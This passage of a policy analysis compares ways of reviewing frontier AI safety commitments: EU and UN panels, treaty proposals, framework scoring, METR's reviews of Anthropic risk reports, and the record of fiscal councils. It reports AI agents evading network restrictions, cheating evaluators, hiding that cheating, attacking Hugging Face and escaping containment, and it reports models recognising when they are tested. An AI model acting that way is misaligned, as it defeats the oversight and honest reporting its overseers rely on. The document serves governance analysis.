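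An alert is therefore a response to signs of a risk, not a prior opinion or a veto. The AI Office can act on a framework without the panel examining it first, and a developer can release a model without waiting for the panel. A review council would instead examine frameworks beforehand.

The panel also has difficulty getting confidential evidence. The member in charge of a task, called the rapporteur, can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer, but a third of the panel (20 members) must support the request, and the AI Office can refuse it. The rapporteur must also show that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request goes no further than necessary.

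If it agrees, only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task, normally two, may read what the developer sends, and only for a limited time. If these documents contained the evidence for an alert, at least 28 of the 31 members who must vote for it would have to rely on what their three colleagues could tell them without revealing anything confidential. This protects trade secrets well, but it's a poor way to reach an expert judgement, and a council meant to give its opinion before the regulator decides would need wider access.

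### What the panel did in the autumn of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents that summer before making them public, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The panel held a special meeting on these incidents more than two months later, on 9 October. Members also discussed whether people can still monitor what models do, and what happens when AI improves AI.

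The panel then contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent the two companies. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the case had affected the EU, and what the company had since changed in its risk assessment and its safety and security practices. The answers could show whether the companies' commitments were strong enough. But the regulator sent the questions after the harm, and the panel does not have to publish a judgement on the replies.

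The Act's reach is also uncertain, and a court may have to decide it. Punto Informatico reports that some legal experts think the Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Act would not apply to a model in testing until after its containment had failed. The EU AI Act Newsletter relays a broader view, that the Act covers cyber risks from the earliest stage of training if the developer plans to offer the model in Europe.

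On 23 November the panel held its second regular meeting, the first in person. The AI Office described its first enforcement actions. Almost six months after their appointment, members were still discussing the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons and loss of control.

The Commission's accounts of the two meetings mention no qualified alert, and none is publicly known. The panel may have seen no need for one because the AI Office was already questioning the companies, so the lack of an alert is little evidence of whether the procedure works.

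### The UN's panel and the Hugging Face incident

The UN's panel has 40 experts, whom member states appoint from the secretary-general's shortlist. It plays no part in enforcing any law. According to UNRIC's *AI explained*, the panel found in its preliminary report of July 2026 that developers themselves conduct many of the safety assessments, and that the more than 40 governance frameworks and ethical guidelines worldwide are fragmented and rarely tested.

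On 21 September the panel published its first thematic brief, on OpenAI's agents and their attack on Hugging Face. The brief describes how the agents got around network restrictions, communicated across test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps.

The brief distinguishes this from an ordinary mistake. Making a system more capable usually helps if it gives wrong answers because it lacks knowledge, but can make a capable system more dangerous if it pursues a goal its user doesn't want, because it gets better at reaching that goal. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel's finding that several layers of protection failed at once: network isolation, handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring, and response.

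A developer may keep a promise to test its safeguards against today's models, but that commitment may still be inadequate if the safeguards stop working once agents can understand them and plan around them. The panel left open whether this will happen, and did not estimate how likely or how near a severe loss of control is.

The panel worked from the two companies' disclosures, the METR investigation and wider research. It had no right to inspect OpenAI, so it relied on what the company had chosen to reveal and on outsiders the company had let in. It reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments but made no recommendations. The panel published its brief within four weeks of METR's report, which is very fast for an international body. It did so by releasing an unedited version on a single subject, without waiting for its comprehensive report.

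### The dispute over the panel's independence

Tucker and colleagues, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, questioned the panel's independence in July, asking whether governments can change its texts and whether it chooses its own subjects. Its secretariat belongs to a UN office with its own policy agenda. The panel names its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund), but the preliminary report did not give the amounts or conditions of their funding, or individual members' declarations of interest.

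They also found that the report criticised developers for assessing themselves but relied heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do. They would have liked the report to show the actual disagreements, but it presented a broad consensus and noted only that no member endorsed every point. They say that none of this is evidence of capture and that they don't doubt the members' integrity.

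The critics' remedies include a published method for reaching conclusions, records of the UN panel's deliberations, a conflict-of-interest committee that can exclude members from a subject, and pooled funding that ties no government's money to a particular report. These requests are reasonable, and the EU panel already meets one of them by publishing each member's declaration of interests. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the UN panel, so the critics don't object to having one.

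In October, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) criticized the panel's brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the model did what OpenAI had set it up to do, and that the failure was the company's. The panel, they say, shifted blame from the company to the software by writing about agents that "willingly" took risks for the group. They would rely on liability for corporate misconduct, which does not depend on contested predictions of catastrophe.

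They are right about some of the language in the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), but the brief does say that words like "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for behaviour that follows from companies' choices. Its immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity was neglected. It also discusses liability, including losses too large for one company to pay.

The panel is not publicly known to have replied directly to either article. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that Guterres encouraged experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to engage with the panel. Their involvement may give the panel better information, but it makes the missing declarations more important.

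An earlier Oxford proposal would have set open rules for state influence. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested a panel of 15 to 20 experts without direct ties to industry or government, and a separate council of 40 member states. A state that disagreed with the annual report could add a footnote. Changing the experts' words would require the agreement of two-thirds of the council, or 27 states if all of them voted. Governments could still rewrite a finding they disliked, but a single government couldn't delay it, as it can in a body that works by consensus, and readers would see which states dissented.

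### An agency or a treaty

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) goes beyond scientific advice. In it, 20 countries, led by Finland and Norway, and the president of the European Commission ask companies to accept compulsory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. The text doesn't specify whom this institution would verify or what would happen if it found a problem.

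Its two sponsors differ on where to put it. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer a new body like the IAEA within the UN system, but wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the body only because it belongs to the UN. SBS's *20개국 "AI를 인간 통제하에" 선언…양대산맥 미·중은 빠져*, citing Politico, reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, hopes the G7 and G20 will take it up because they are more focused. A smaller group could agree faster, but it would leave out most of the small states with the greatest need for shared expertise.

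A treaty obliges the states that join it, but each state reports on itself unless there is an agency with the staff to check what it does. An agency without a treaty can inspect only where someone invites it, which is AISI's position in Britain. Prime Minister Burnham's principles for an international agreement include checks by independent experts, so his agreement would need someone to carry them out.

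Belfield (2024) combines national and international regulation in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. National regulators would require risk assessments before large training runs and might eventually approve each run and release. An International AI Agency, grown out of the existing network of government testing institutes, would harmonise and monitor these national systems and help countries share in the benefits of AI. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would enforce the arrangement by barring states without a certified system of regulation from importing the most advanced chips.

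The plan relies on the small number of companies that make advanced chips. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each type of controlled nuclear equipment, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain. Each chip would have its own number in a registry, and auditors could later make random checks to see where the chips had gone.

He acknowledges that the plan would make much less sense if developers no longer needed such concentrations of chips, and that building the institutions could take decades. The plan is also politically difficult, because an AI treaty modelled on the nuclear one would exempt the countries it most needs to cover, those with the most dangerous models. The nuclear treaty requires full inspections only of states without nuclear weapons, and lets the five recognised nuclear powers decide which civilian sites to open. A ban on chip imports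 would also put much less pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips, than on a country that has to buy them.

Tucker and colleagues would rather build on instruments already in operation, such as the EU's AI Act, China's binding rules and the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI. This would be quicker than negotiating a new treaty, but none of these gives an international body the right to judge an American developer's framework before release.

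### Checking the developer or checking its regulator

Belfield's agency would mostly check states and leave national regulators to inspect developers, a job that requires different powers. He does include trial inspections of data centres as a late step.

| Arrangement | Main subject of its checks | Strongest step it could take |
|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | Models and their providers | An alert that the AI Office must consider |
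| UN panel | The scientific evidence | A public report |
| Institution in the 20-country call | Not yet settled | Convening states when a model crosses a threshold |
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | National systems of regulation | Refusing certification, which cuts off advanced chips |

A government might find it easier to accept an international review of its regulator than an international inspection of its developers. To inspect a developer, an international team would need to enter its offices, question its staff and read its test results. To review a regulator, the team could ask for the files on a few decisions and check whether the regulator received the evidence its own law requires, whether anyone with the right training read it, and whether the regulator ordered a change when examiners found a weak safeguard. The team could answer most of these questions without seeing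 a model's weights or learning how to use the model for an attack.

The method would also help expose states that shield their own developers, because a pattern of unexplained leniency would show up in the files. Article 68 does not give the EU's scientific panel the task of assessing the AI Office in the way that the European Fiscal Board assesses how the Commission applies the EU's budget rules.

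A team that reads only the regulator's files can't find what the regulator missed. A regulator's files would have contained nothing about the traffic from OpenAI's agents during the two months OpenAI took to understand it. A regulator could also follow every step of a procedure that relies on a poor test. To notice that, the team would need people who could judge the test and sometimes repeat it, which brings back much of the need for access to the model.

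Certification has a further weakness if a country's access to chips depends on it. Cutting a country off from advanced computing would be such a severe response to a lax regulator that the agency might never do it. Published findings on individual decisions would be a milder sanction that the agency could use often, but they would need a national standard to judge those decisions against, which the United States seemed to lack in June 2026.

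## Can outsiders judge whether a commitment is feasible and ambitious enough?

A review council, a regulator, a private verifier and an international panel would all have to tell a strong safety commitment from a weak one. If outsiders can't do this, it hardly matters which of them is chosen. Researchers have tried to judge commitments by scoring the frameworks that companies publish and by checking a company's private evidence with its permission.

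### Scoring the documents

Stelling and colleagues made the most detailed attempt at scoring. They broke a model of risk management, based on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, into 65 criteria. They marked each of the twelve companies from 0 to 100 percent on every criterion and published the reasoning behind all 780 marks. A subject that a company's framework never mentions gets 0, a sketchy treatment gets 25, and a thorough one with small gaps gets 75. They weighted the criteria by how important they thought each was, but the four groups of criteria (identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance) count equally.

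Total scores run from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. (Anthropic's score is for its policy before the February 2026 rewrite.) Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 percent on describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, and none scored above 10 percent on looking for risks that nobody has listed yet. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as the share of jailbreak attempts that may succeed.

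The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54 percent, three times the median, if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion. This is useful evidence about feasibility, because a company can't easily call a promise impossible when a competitor has already made it. But the competitor may not have kept it. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its model Grok 4 without the document that normally contains them.

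One researcher scored three of the groups and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the marks, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This probably made the marks more consistent, but it doesn't measure how much two people scoring separately would have differed.

Comparing scores from different organisations gives a rough idea of how reliable they are. Stelling and colleagues give Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, while AI Lab Watch gives Meta 5 and Google DeepMind 20. Stelling and colleagues say they count only promises in frameworks, whereas others also count work such as safety research. The gap therefore doesn't prove that anyone scored carelessly, but a regulator asking which company is safer would get two different answers.

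The ranking also depends on the weights. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point overall because it is well ahead on governance, 49 percent to 35. If governance counted for less than about 19 percent of the total instead of 25, OpenAI would come first. (SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, discloses that it helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.)

A bigger problem is that a weak promise can still score well. As the researchers acknowledge, a company can earn marks for defining a threshold too high to catch a dangerous model, or for promising an audit and then choosing an incompetent auditor. xAI's framework puts its limit for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Both thresholds are fairly specific, but neither company states what probability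 of such harm it would accept, so readers can't work out how much risk either promise would remove.

### Why compliance is easier to judge

Homewood and colleagues had to make several choices when they designed their compliance reviews, and an adequacy review would face the same ones.

The reviewers could be large accounting firms, which have long experience of compliance work and keeping secrets but know little about frontier AI. They could also be evaluators such as METR and Apollo, which know the models well but had never carried out a compliance review when the paper appeared. The authors therefore pair an accounting firm with an evaluator in their more ambitious design, but warn that this can make it unclear who is responsible for the result.

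The reviewer's judgment also depends on how much they can see. Documents and interviews can show whether procedures exist and staff follow them, but the reviewer needs access to models and system logs to find out whether the safeguards work. More access makes the findings more reliable but also makes a leak more damaging. Homewood and colleagues mention an insider at Amazon Web Services who noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to reach the bank Capital One's data. Even when the reviewer has access, employees who fear their managers or a lawsuit may withhold information or move sensitive conversations to places the reviewer can't read.

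The company also has to decide what to publish, from nothing to a detailed report with follow-up actions. Even under the most comprehensive design in the paper, the public gets only a summary, while key stakeholders receive the detailed results privately. Confidentiality may encourage staff to speak openly, but anyone who sees only the summary has to trust it. The authors suggest that the reviewer could write the summary instead of the company, which seems like the minimum for a review that a regulator will rely on.

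Compliance is easier to judge than adequacy because the company has already set the standard and the reviewer mostly checks things that have already happened. Suppose a company promises in its framework to keep a model's safety case (a structured argument that its risk is acceptable) accurate after release. Homewood and colleagues turn this into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company has named two people to monitor the safety case and whether it reviews the threats every quarter.

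A reviewer assessing adequacy would have to judge whether every quarter is often enough. That depends on how quickly models and attackers improve and how much harm an outdated safety case could do, so the reviewer would partly be relying on forecasts.

Vague promises blur this distinction. Homewood and colleagues say a reviewer could either spend time defining a vague promise's terms or report that compliance is impossible to determine. The second option could still be useful to a regulator, because it would produce a list of promises that are too vague to check.

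Feasibility is easier to judge than ambition. A reviewer can ask who will do the work, by when and with what method, and can later find out whether the company managed it. But if a commitment is meant to prevent a rare catastrophe, years without one are very weak evidence that it was ambitious enough.

### What METR found in Anthropic's evidence

Since 2025, METR has published three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. METR assessed whether the evidence supported the company's conclusions about particular models, which is not quite the same as judging its commitments. But the reviews are the best available test of whether outsiders can assess a safety argument when they see more information than the public does.

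Two of the reviews were about sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The third was about models that automate research.

| Published | Anthropic's conclusion | What METR could use | Main objection | Did METR agree with the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low | Unredacted report, internal review, written answers, one formal staff interview | The model might pursue bad goals without writing down any reasoning about them | Yes |
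| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | The model might recognise tests and behave better in them | Yes, helped by its record in public use |
| May 2026 | Risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | Private supplement with survey questions and some monitoring results | A small staff survey was too weak to support the conclusion | Yes, but only because of evidence from outside the report |

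The most useful example is in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), where an outsider's questions apparently led Anthropic to learn something about its own model. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. Several concerned the model's chain of thought, which is useful for spotting bad intentions only if training hasn't taught the model to keep them out of it. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

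METR's access had limits. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers, to check for misrepresentation, but had managed only one interview by the time it published. It also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of the difference in computing power between one model and the next. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three and nine, largely because Anthropic had changed its report. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company's team largely agreed with METR and an internal review but did not endorse every concern. It thought more time could have settled some of the disagreements.

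The disagreement was sharper in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from its tests. METR marked itself "uncertain" on this, partly because it knew of misbehaviour that the tests had missed. In its own measurements, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model, though it had not checked the two models in the same way.

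Anthropic revised this report too, which led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones. METR kept its two major objections, that the model might recognise when it was being tested and that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do. METR also recommended that Anthropic monitor close to 100 percent of the activity in Claude Code, its programming tool, instead of 10 percent. This recommendation is a judgement about ambition, and METR had to know the company's safeguards well to make it.

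In both 2026 reviews, METR's agreement with Anthropic depended partly on how Opus 4.6 had behaved since its release. In March, METR wrote that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In May, it wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had Anthropic's original report to rely on.

A council that has to give its opinion before release would not have that record, which is a serious difficulty. It might have to report that the evidence was inadequate for a model that later turned out to be fine. A release to a few customers could supply some of the missing evidence, but only for models safe enough to release to anyone at all.

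Anthropic also kept a good deal of control. It could have vetoed publication of either 2026 review but didn't, and METR wants to limit the company to removing sensitive information in future. METR reworded one minor point in the March review to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Not every risk report gets such a review. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested one for the August 2026 report but had not done so, and thinks it should next time.

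METR has also done its own assessment rather than checking a company's argument. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the result: agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. METR did not predict that OpenAI's agents would attack Hugging Face in July, but before the attack it had identified loss of control inside the companies as a realistic problem, while there was still time to act on it.

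### One commitment, assessed in two parts

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that it would need to make its Risk Reports more comprehensive if it became less confident that Opus 4.6 was unable to fully automate research in AI or other key fields. METR agreed with this statement in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), but did not examine how much protection the commitment would give. METR's evidence makes it possible to assess this, and the assessment below illustrates how a council might do so.

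The council first needs a standard. Anthropic called the risk "very low" without giving a number. METR suggested that the company's staff survey should offer an answer closer to "very low", such as a chance below 1 percent within three months. If the council adopted this figure, Anthropic would have to write the fuller report once there was a 1 percent chance that its model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months. The council should acknowledge that choosing 1 percent is a value judgement.

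The commitment is feasible only if Anthropic can write the fuller report and notice when it is due. Writing it looks easy, since the company already publishes Risk Reports regularly and gave METR extra evidence on request.

Noticing whether a standard has been met is much harder. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The lowest possible answer was that the model was unlikely to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, which meant a chance below 50 percent. If all 16 had thought the chance was 40 percent, they would all have chosen this answer. Anthropic therefore couldn't tell from the survey whether it had met a 1 percent standard, even if every answer was honest and correct.

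In their first answers, three employees thought the model was likely to reach the threshold, and two thought it already could. Anthropic contacted these five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of them had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) treated this as a significant issue in its original review and expected Anthropic to correct its report. METR also noted that following up only with employees who gave worrying answers could bias the result, though the summaries it saw showed no sign of strong pressure.

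METR recommended a larger sample, more neutral wording and a finer scale of answers, and Anthropic could probably make these changes for its next report. They may not be enough, because METR's earlier experiments with software developers had made it doubt that people can judge accurately how AI affects their own work. METR therefore also suggested that the company track other signs of faster progress, such as the efficiency of its algorithms. Anthropic seems able to write the report but not yet to tell reliably when it should, though it could get better at this with little effort.

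**Ambition.** The commitment takes effect only when Anthropic starts to suspect that its model may be capable of full automation. METR argued that AI progress could speed up dramatically before that point. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress could become too fast to control even while people still chose the direction of research. The commitment might therefore take effect too late.

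At that point, Anthropic promises just a more comprehensive report, which reduces the risk only if someone acts on it. The council could say with some confidence that this commitment would remove little risk by itself. That doesn't mean the policy as a whole is weak, because other parts of it deal with safeguards.

It could not say how large the remaining risk is. The chance of a catastrophe by this route is the chance that the model can automate research, multiplied by the chance of a catastrophe if it can:

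P(catastrophe) = P(automation) × P(catastrophe given automation)

Suppose the government wants the total chance of a catastrophe to stay below one in a thousand. If the evidence shows only that the chance of a model being able to automate research is below 50 percent, the chance of a catastrophe given automation would have to be below 0.2 percent. If better evidence shows that the chance of automation is below 1 percent, the chance of a catastrophe given automation could be as high as 10 percent. The council can therefore explain why better evidence about automation is worth having. But nobody has measured how likely a catastrophe would be once a model could automate research, so the council can't say whether the total is above or below the government's limit.

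The evidence also can't settle whether one in a thousand is the right limit, or whether reaching the threshold should lead to a longer report or a pause. The council should return those questions to whoever is legally responsible for them.

### Is the science too weak?

Many evaluators would say that even this assessment overstates their field's reliability. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make sure test results reveal much beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, said that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that each step towards multi-agent systems adds more sources of variation. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that evaluators are losing the ability to test them without the models detecting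 it.

Evaluators are also short of time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

If the tests are this poor, an official verdict could do harm. A regulator might relax because a council had found a framework adequate, when the council had been guessing. This is a good argument against a simple pass-or-fail verdict, especially for commitments meant to prevent rare catastrophes.

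A reviewer can give a more detailed judgment than pass or fail. METR separately graded how clearly Anthropic had presented its evidence, how well the company had reasoned from it, and whether METR agreed with the conclusion. This let METR accept that a risk was very low and still find that Anthropic had failed to show it. Noticing the flaw in the survey required careful reading and access to the questions, but no advance in evaluation science.

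Outsiders can find some gaps even without private access. MCNAIR published a review of Anthropic's findings on chemical and biological weapons for Claude Mythos 5.1. The review looked at how Anthropic tests whether a model can replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test for this was from May 2026, and they urged Anthropic to develop new ones with third parties.

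Even weak tests can support some conclusions. Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks to serve a distant goal. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that it is hard to say at any given time whether evaluations are sufficient, but that their results are among the industry's best evidence about safety.

A regulator also can't wait for the science to mature. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which acting too early may entrench bad policy and acting too late may leave society exposed. A regulator deciding alone, a council and an insurer all have to rely on the same tests. The weak science is therefore a reason for any reviewer to be modest, but little reason to prefer one over another.

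If a reviewer reports both agreement and doubts, the company can quote only the agreement. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that METR's external testing was "consistent with" its conclusion about automated AI research. That may be a fair summary of those tests. But Anthropic could have used the same words for METR's May review of Opus 4.6, and readers would not have guessed that METR had found the company's evidence inadequate. A council should therefore publish its own text.

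The council should also state which missing evidence would change its mind. It is more useful to tell a regulator that a staff survey doesn't rule out a 40 percent chance, and that a better survey is possible by the next report, than to say only that a risk is uncertain. Until the better survey is done, the regulator still has to decide what to assume. If it assumes the model is below the threshold, the developer gains from leaving the evidence weak. Assuming the model may have crossed the threshold gives the developer a reason to run the better survey quickly, but it may hold up a harmless model until the results are in.

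## What budget and climate councils have achieved

Even if a review council can judge a commitment well, the regulator may ignore its opinion. Nobody has yet tried such a council for AI developers, but independent bodies have published opinions on government budgets for decades and on climate plans since the late 2000s. Their record is probably the best evidence on whether a published opinion changes what people in power do.

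Policy Exchange modelled its Office for Superintelligence on Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). The OBR has operated for more than fifteen years, and a parliamentary committee examined it closely in 2025 and 2026.

### How the OBR works

Before 2010, the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, wrote its own forecasts and the chancellor signed them off. They were consistently too optimistic, according to the Institute for Government's *Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR)*. A chancellor who forecasts strong growth can plan to spend more without appearing to break any limit. The OBR took over the forecasting to remove that temptation.

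The government still sets the fiscal rules. Under the current rules, as described in the Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026), the current budget, which excludes investment, must be in surplus by 2029–30, and debt must be falling as a share of the economy by then. The OBR forecasts whether the government will meet these rules and by what margin, known as headroom.

By law, the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) may see any government information it reasonably needs, and officials must explain that information on request. The OBR has only about 50 permanent staff. Robert Chote, its first chair, said that in his day the equivalent of another 125 full-time officials in tax, welfare and other departments supplied material for the forecast (Treasury Committee, *The OBR*, 2026, February transcript). Before each budget, the OBR and the Treasury exchange drafts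 in private. Government analysts estimate what each new measure will cost, and the OBR decides whether the estimates are reasonable.

Twice a year, the OBR publishes a forecast covering at least five years, normally alongside the government's budget or spring statement. It also publishes an annual evaluation of its past errors, and a report on long-term risks with 50-year projections.

The law bars the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) from recommending policies, although Chote said that 42 of the world's roughly 55 fiscal councils do so. If a budget would break the fiscal rules, the OBR says so, and ministers can change the budget, change the rules or accept the breach. The chancellor can also reject the forecast and use different assumptions.

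The OBR must normally assume that the government will do what it says, even when experience suggests otherwise. For example, governments repeatedly say they will raise fuel duty with inflation but do not. The OBR has to include the increases in its main forecast, and can only show separately what happens without them. Chote said this rule is one reason the OBR tends to underestimate borrowing over five years, since governments later spend more than they planned.

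In recent years the OBR has gained the right to replace departments' spending plans with more realistic figures. Chote's successor, Richard Hughes, thinks the OBR needs this right to produce a credible forecast. Chote is wary because, for later years, the OBR would have to predict what a future government will choose.

A review council would face the same problem when a developer promises to invent a safeguard later. If the council assumes the developer will succeed, the framework looks stronger than it is. If it assumes failure, it has to predict the developer's behaviour. The council could publish both assessments, as the OBR does with fuel duty.

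### The budget without a forecast

In September 2022 the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced about £45 billion of tax cuts. The OBR had told him it was ready to provide a forecast, but he didn't ask for one. The pound fell, the government's borrowing costs jumped, and the Bank of England had to buy government bonds to calm the market. Within weeks Kwarteng had lost his job and his successor had reversed most of the cuts.

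The Resolution Foundation, a think tank, treats this episode as strong evidence for the OBR's value. Its submission to the parliamentary inquiry, *The OBR* (Curtice, Smith and Stone, 2026), describes the office as having been excluded from policymaking. But investors might have sold British bonds even with a forecast, because the government had announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would fund them. A forecast would have estimated the shortfall, and perhaps stopped Kwarteng from announcing the cuts. One episode can't show how much of the damage came from the missing forecast.

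In 2024, the UK Parliament stopped chancellors from avoiding an assessment by the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) by not asking for one. Since 15 October of that year, any "fiscally significant" measure must come with an OBR assessment, unless it is a temporary measure in an emergency. The chancellor can still ignore the assessment. A law creating a review council would need the same rule, and a definition of "emergency" narrow enough to exclude a competitor's model release.

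### Which opinions ministers act on

The parliamentary inquiry began in December 2025, after Hughes resigned. A technical error on the OBR's website had let outsiders read its November report before the chancellor delivered her budget. Critics had already complained that the office had too much power, and some politicians spoke as if it could veto government policy.

Chote and Hughes told the MPs that ministers had created this impression themselves. Recent chancellors had promised to meet their fiscal rules while leaving very little headroom, so a small change in the forecast could make them break the rules. David Miles, a member of the committee that runs the OBR, gave an example in the May transcript of the Treasury Committee's *The OBR* (2026). Headroom of plus £5 billion might mean a 51 percent chance of meeting the rule, and minus £5 billion a 49 percent chance. The press and the government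 treat the first as a pass and the second as a failure, although the two forecasts are almost the same.

A worse forecast need not change policy when a chancellor has more headroom. The OBR cut its estimate of headroom by more than £8 billion in October 2026, mainly because of the conflict in the Middle East, according to Investment Week's *OBR cuts fiscal headroom to £15bn by 2029/30 after Middle East shock* (2026). The chancellor, John Healey, still had £15 billion left and chose to absorb the loss.

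The OBR's report on long-term risks gets much less attention. The office has warned for years that debt will eventually rise unsustainably under current policies. Hughes said the government's response has shrunk from over 100 pages to 10 or 20, and that Parliament doesn't debate the report. He spent much of his time as chair watching risks materialise that earlier reports had identified but governments hadn't acted on.

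The same experts write the five-year forecast and the risk report, so credibility can't explain the difference in influence. The forecast accompanies a decision the chancellor has to make, and measures that decision against a rule the government has publicly adopted. Nobody has to make a decision when the risk report comes out. This suggests that a review council's opinion would have much more influence if it were tied to a regulator's decision and a stated standard than if it appeared in a well-argued annual report on the dangers of AI.

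American experience suggests that independent analysis may have limited influence on a legislature's decisions. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress, found that a very large tax and spending bill would barely affect growth, while the administration claimed a huge effect. Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told MPs that at least three outside organisations had reached estimates close to the CBO's. He thought the administration had lost credibility on the point, but Congress passed the bill.

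Attention also has a cost. In 2022 the OBR decided to be more open about how it counts the effects of policies on growth, and the Treasury then overwhelmed it with proposals. It eventually took account of 19 measures, most of them too small to matter. When it introduced a threshold of 0.1 percent of national income in the fifth year, only six of the 19 remained. Yuan Yang, an MP on the committee, cited an account by a former chancellor's chief of staff of how his team once brought England's Chief Medical Officer to a meeting with the OBR, to discuss disorders of muscles and joints. In ten years, Chote never received a Treasury paper admitting that an earlier policy was working less well than expected. (Miles said that most of what departments send isn't lobbying.)

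Developers would have the same incentive to show a review council every favourable test and let it find the unfavourable ones itself. They would also learn where the pass marks are. Laura van Geest, a former head of the CPB, the Dutch fiscal council, said that when it assessed election manifestos with arrows instead of decimals, the parties noticed that an improvement of 0.1 was enough for an upward arrow. A council that graded frameworks in broad bands would probably get many commitments that just reach the next band.

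The Dutch also separate measurement from judgement. If the government has a spending ceiling of 200 and is heading for 202, the CPB reports the 202 and a different body, the Council of State, judges whether the overrun is acceptable. Van Geest thinks this made her position easier than that of the OBR, which produces the official forecast and also judges whether the government will meet its rules. A review council and a regulator could divide their work the same way.

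The inquiry ended in September 2026 with a strong defence of the OBR. In its summary, the Treasury Committee's *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026) rejects fundamental reform and says politicians shouldn't blame the forecaster for difficult choices. It recommends a parliamentary debate on the risk report and an additional ten-year forecast that would not affect the fiscal rules. If a forecast gets its influence from those rules, the ten-year version may also be easy to ignore.

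### What comparisons between countries can tell us

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) keeps the main dataset on fiscal councils in its member countries. Debrun and Kinda compiled the first edition in *Strengthening Post-Crisis Fiscal Credibility* (2014). They found that countries with well-designed councils tend to have sounder public finances and better forecasts. They describe a well-designed council as one that is independent of politics, produces or checks the budget forecasts, monitors the fiscal rules and is prominent in public debate.

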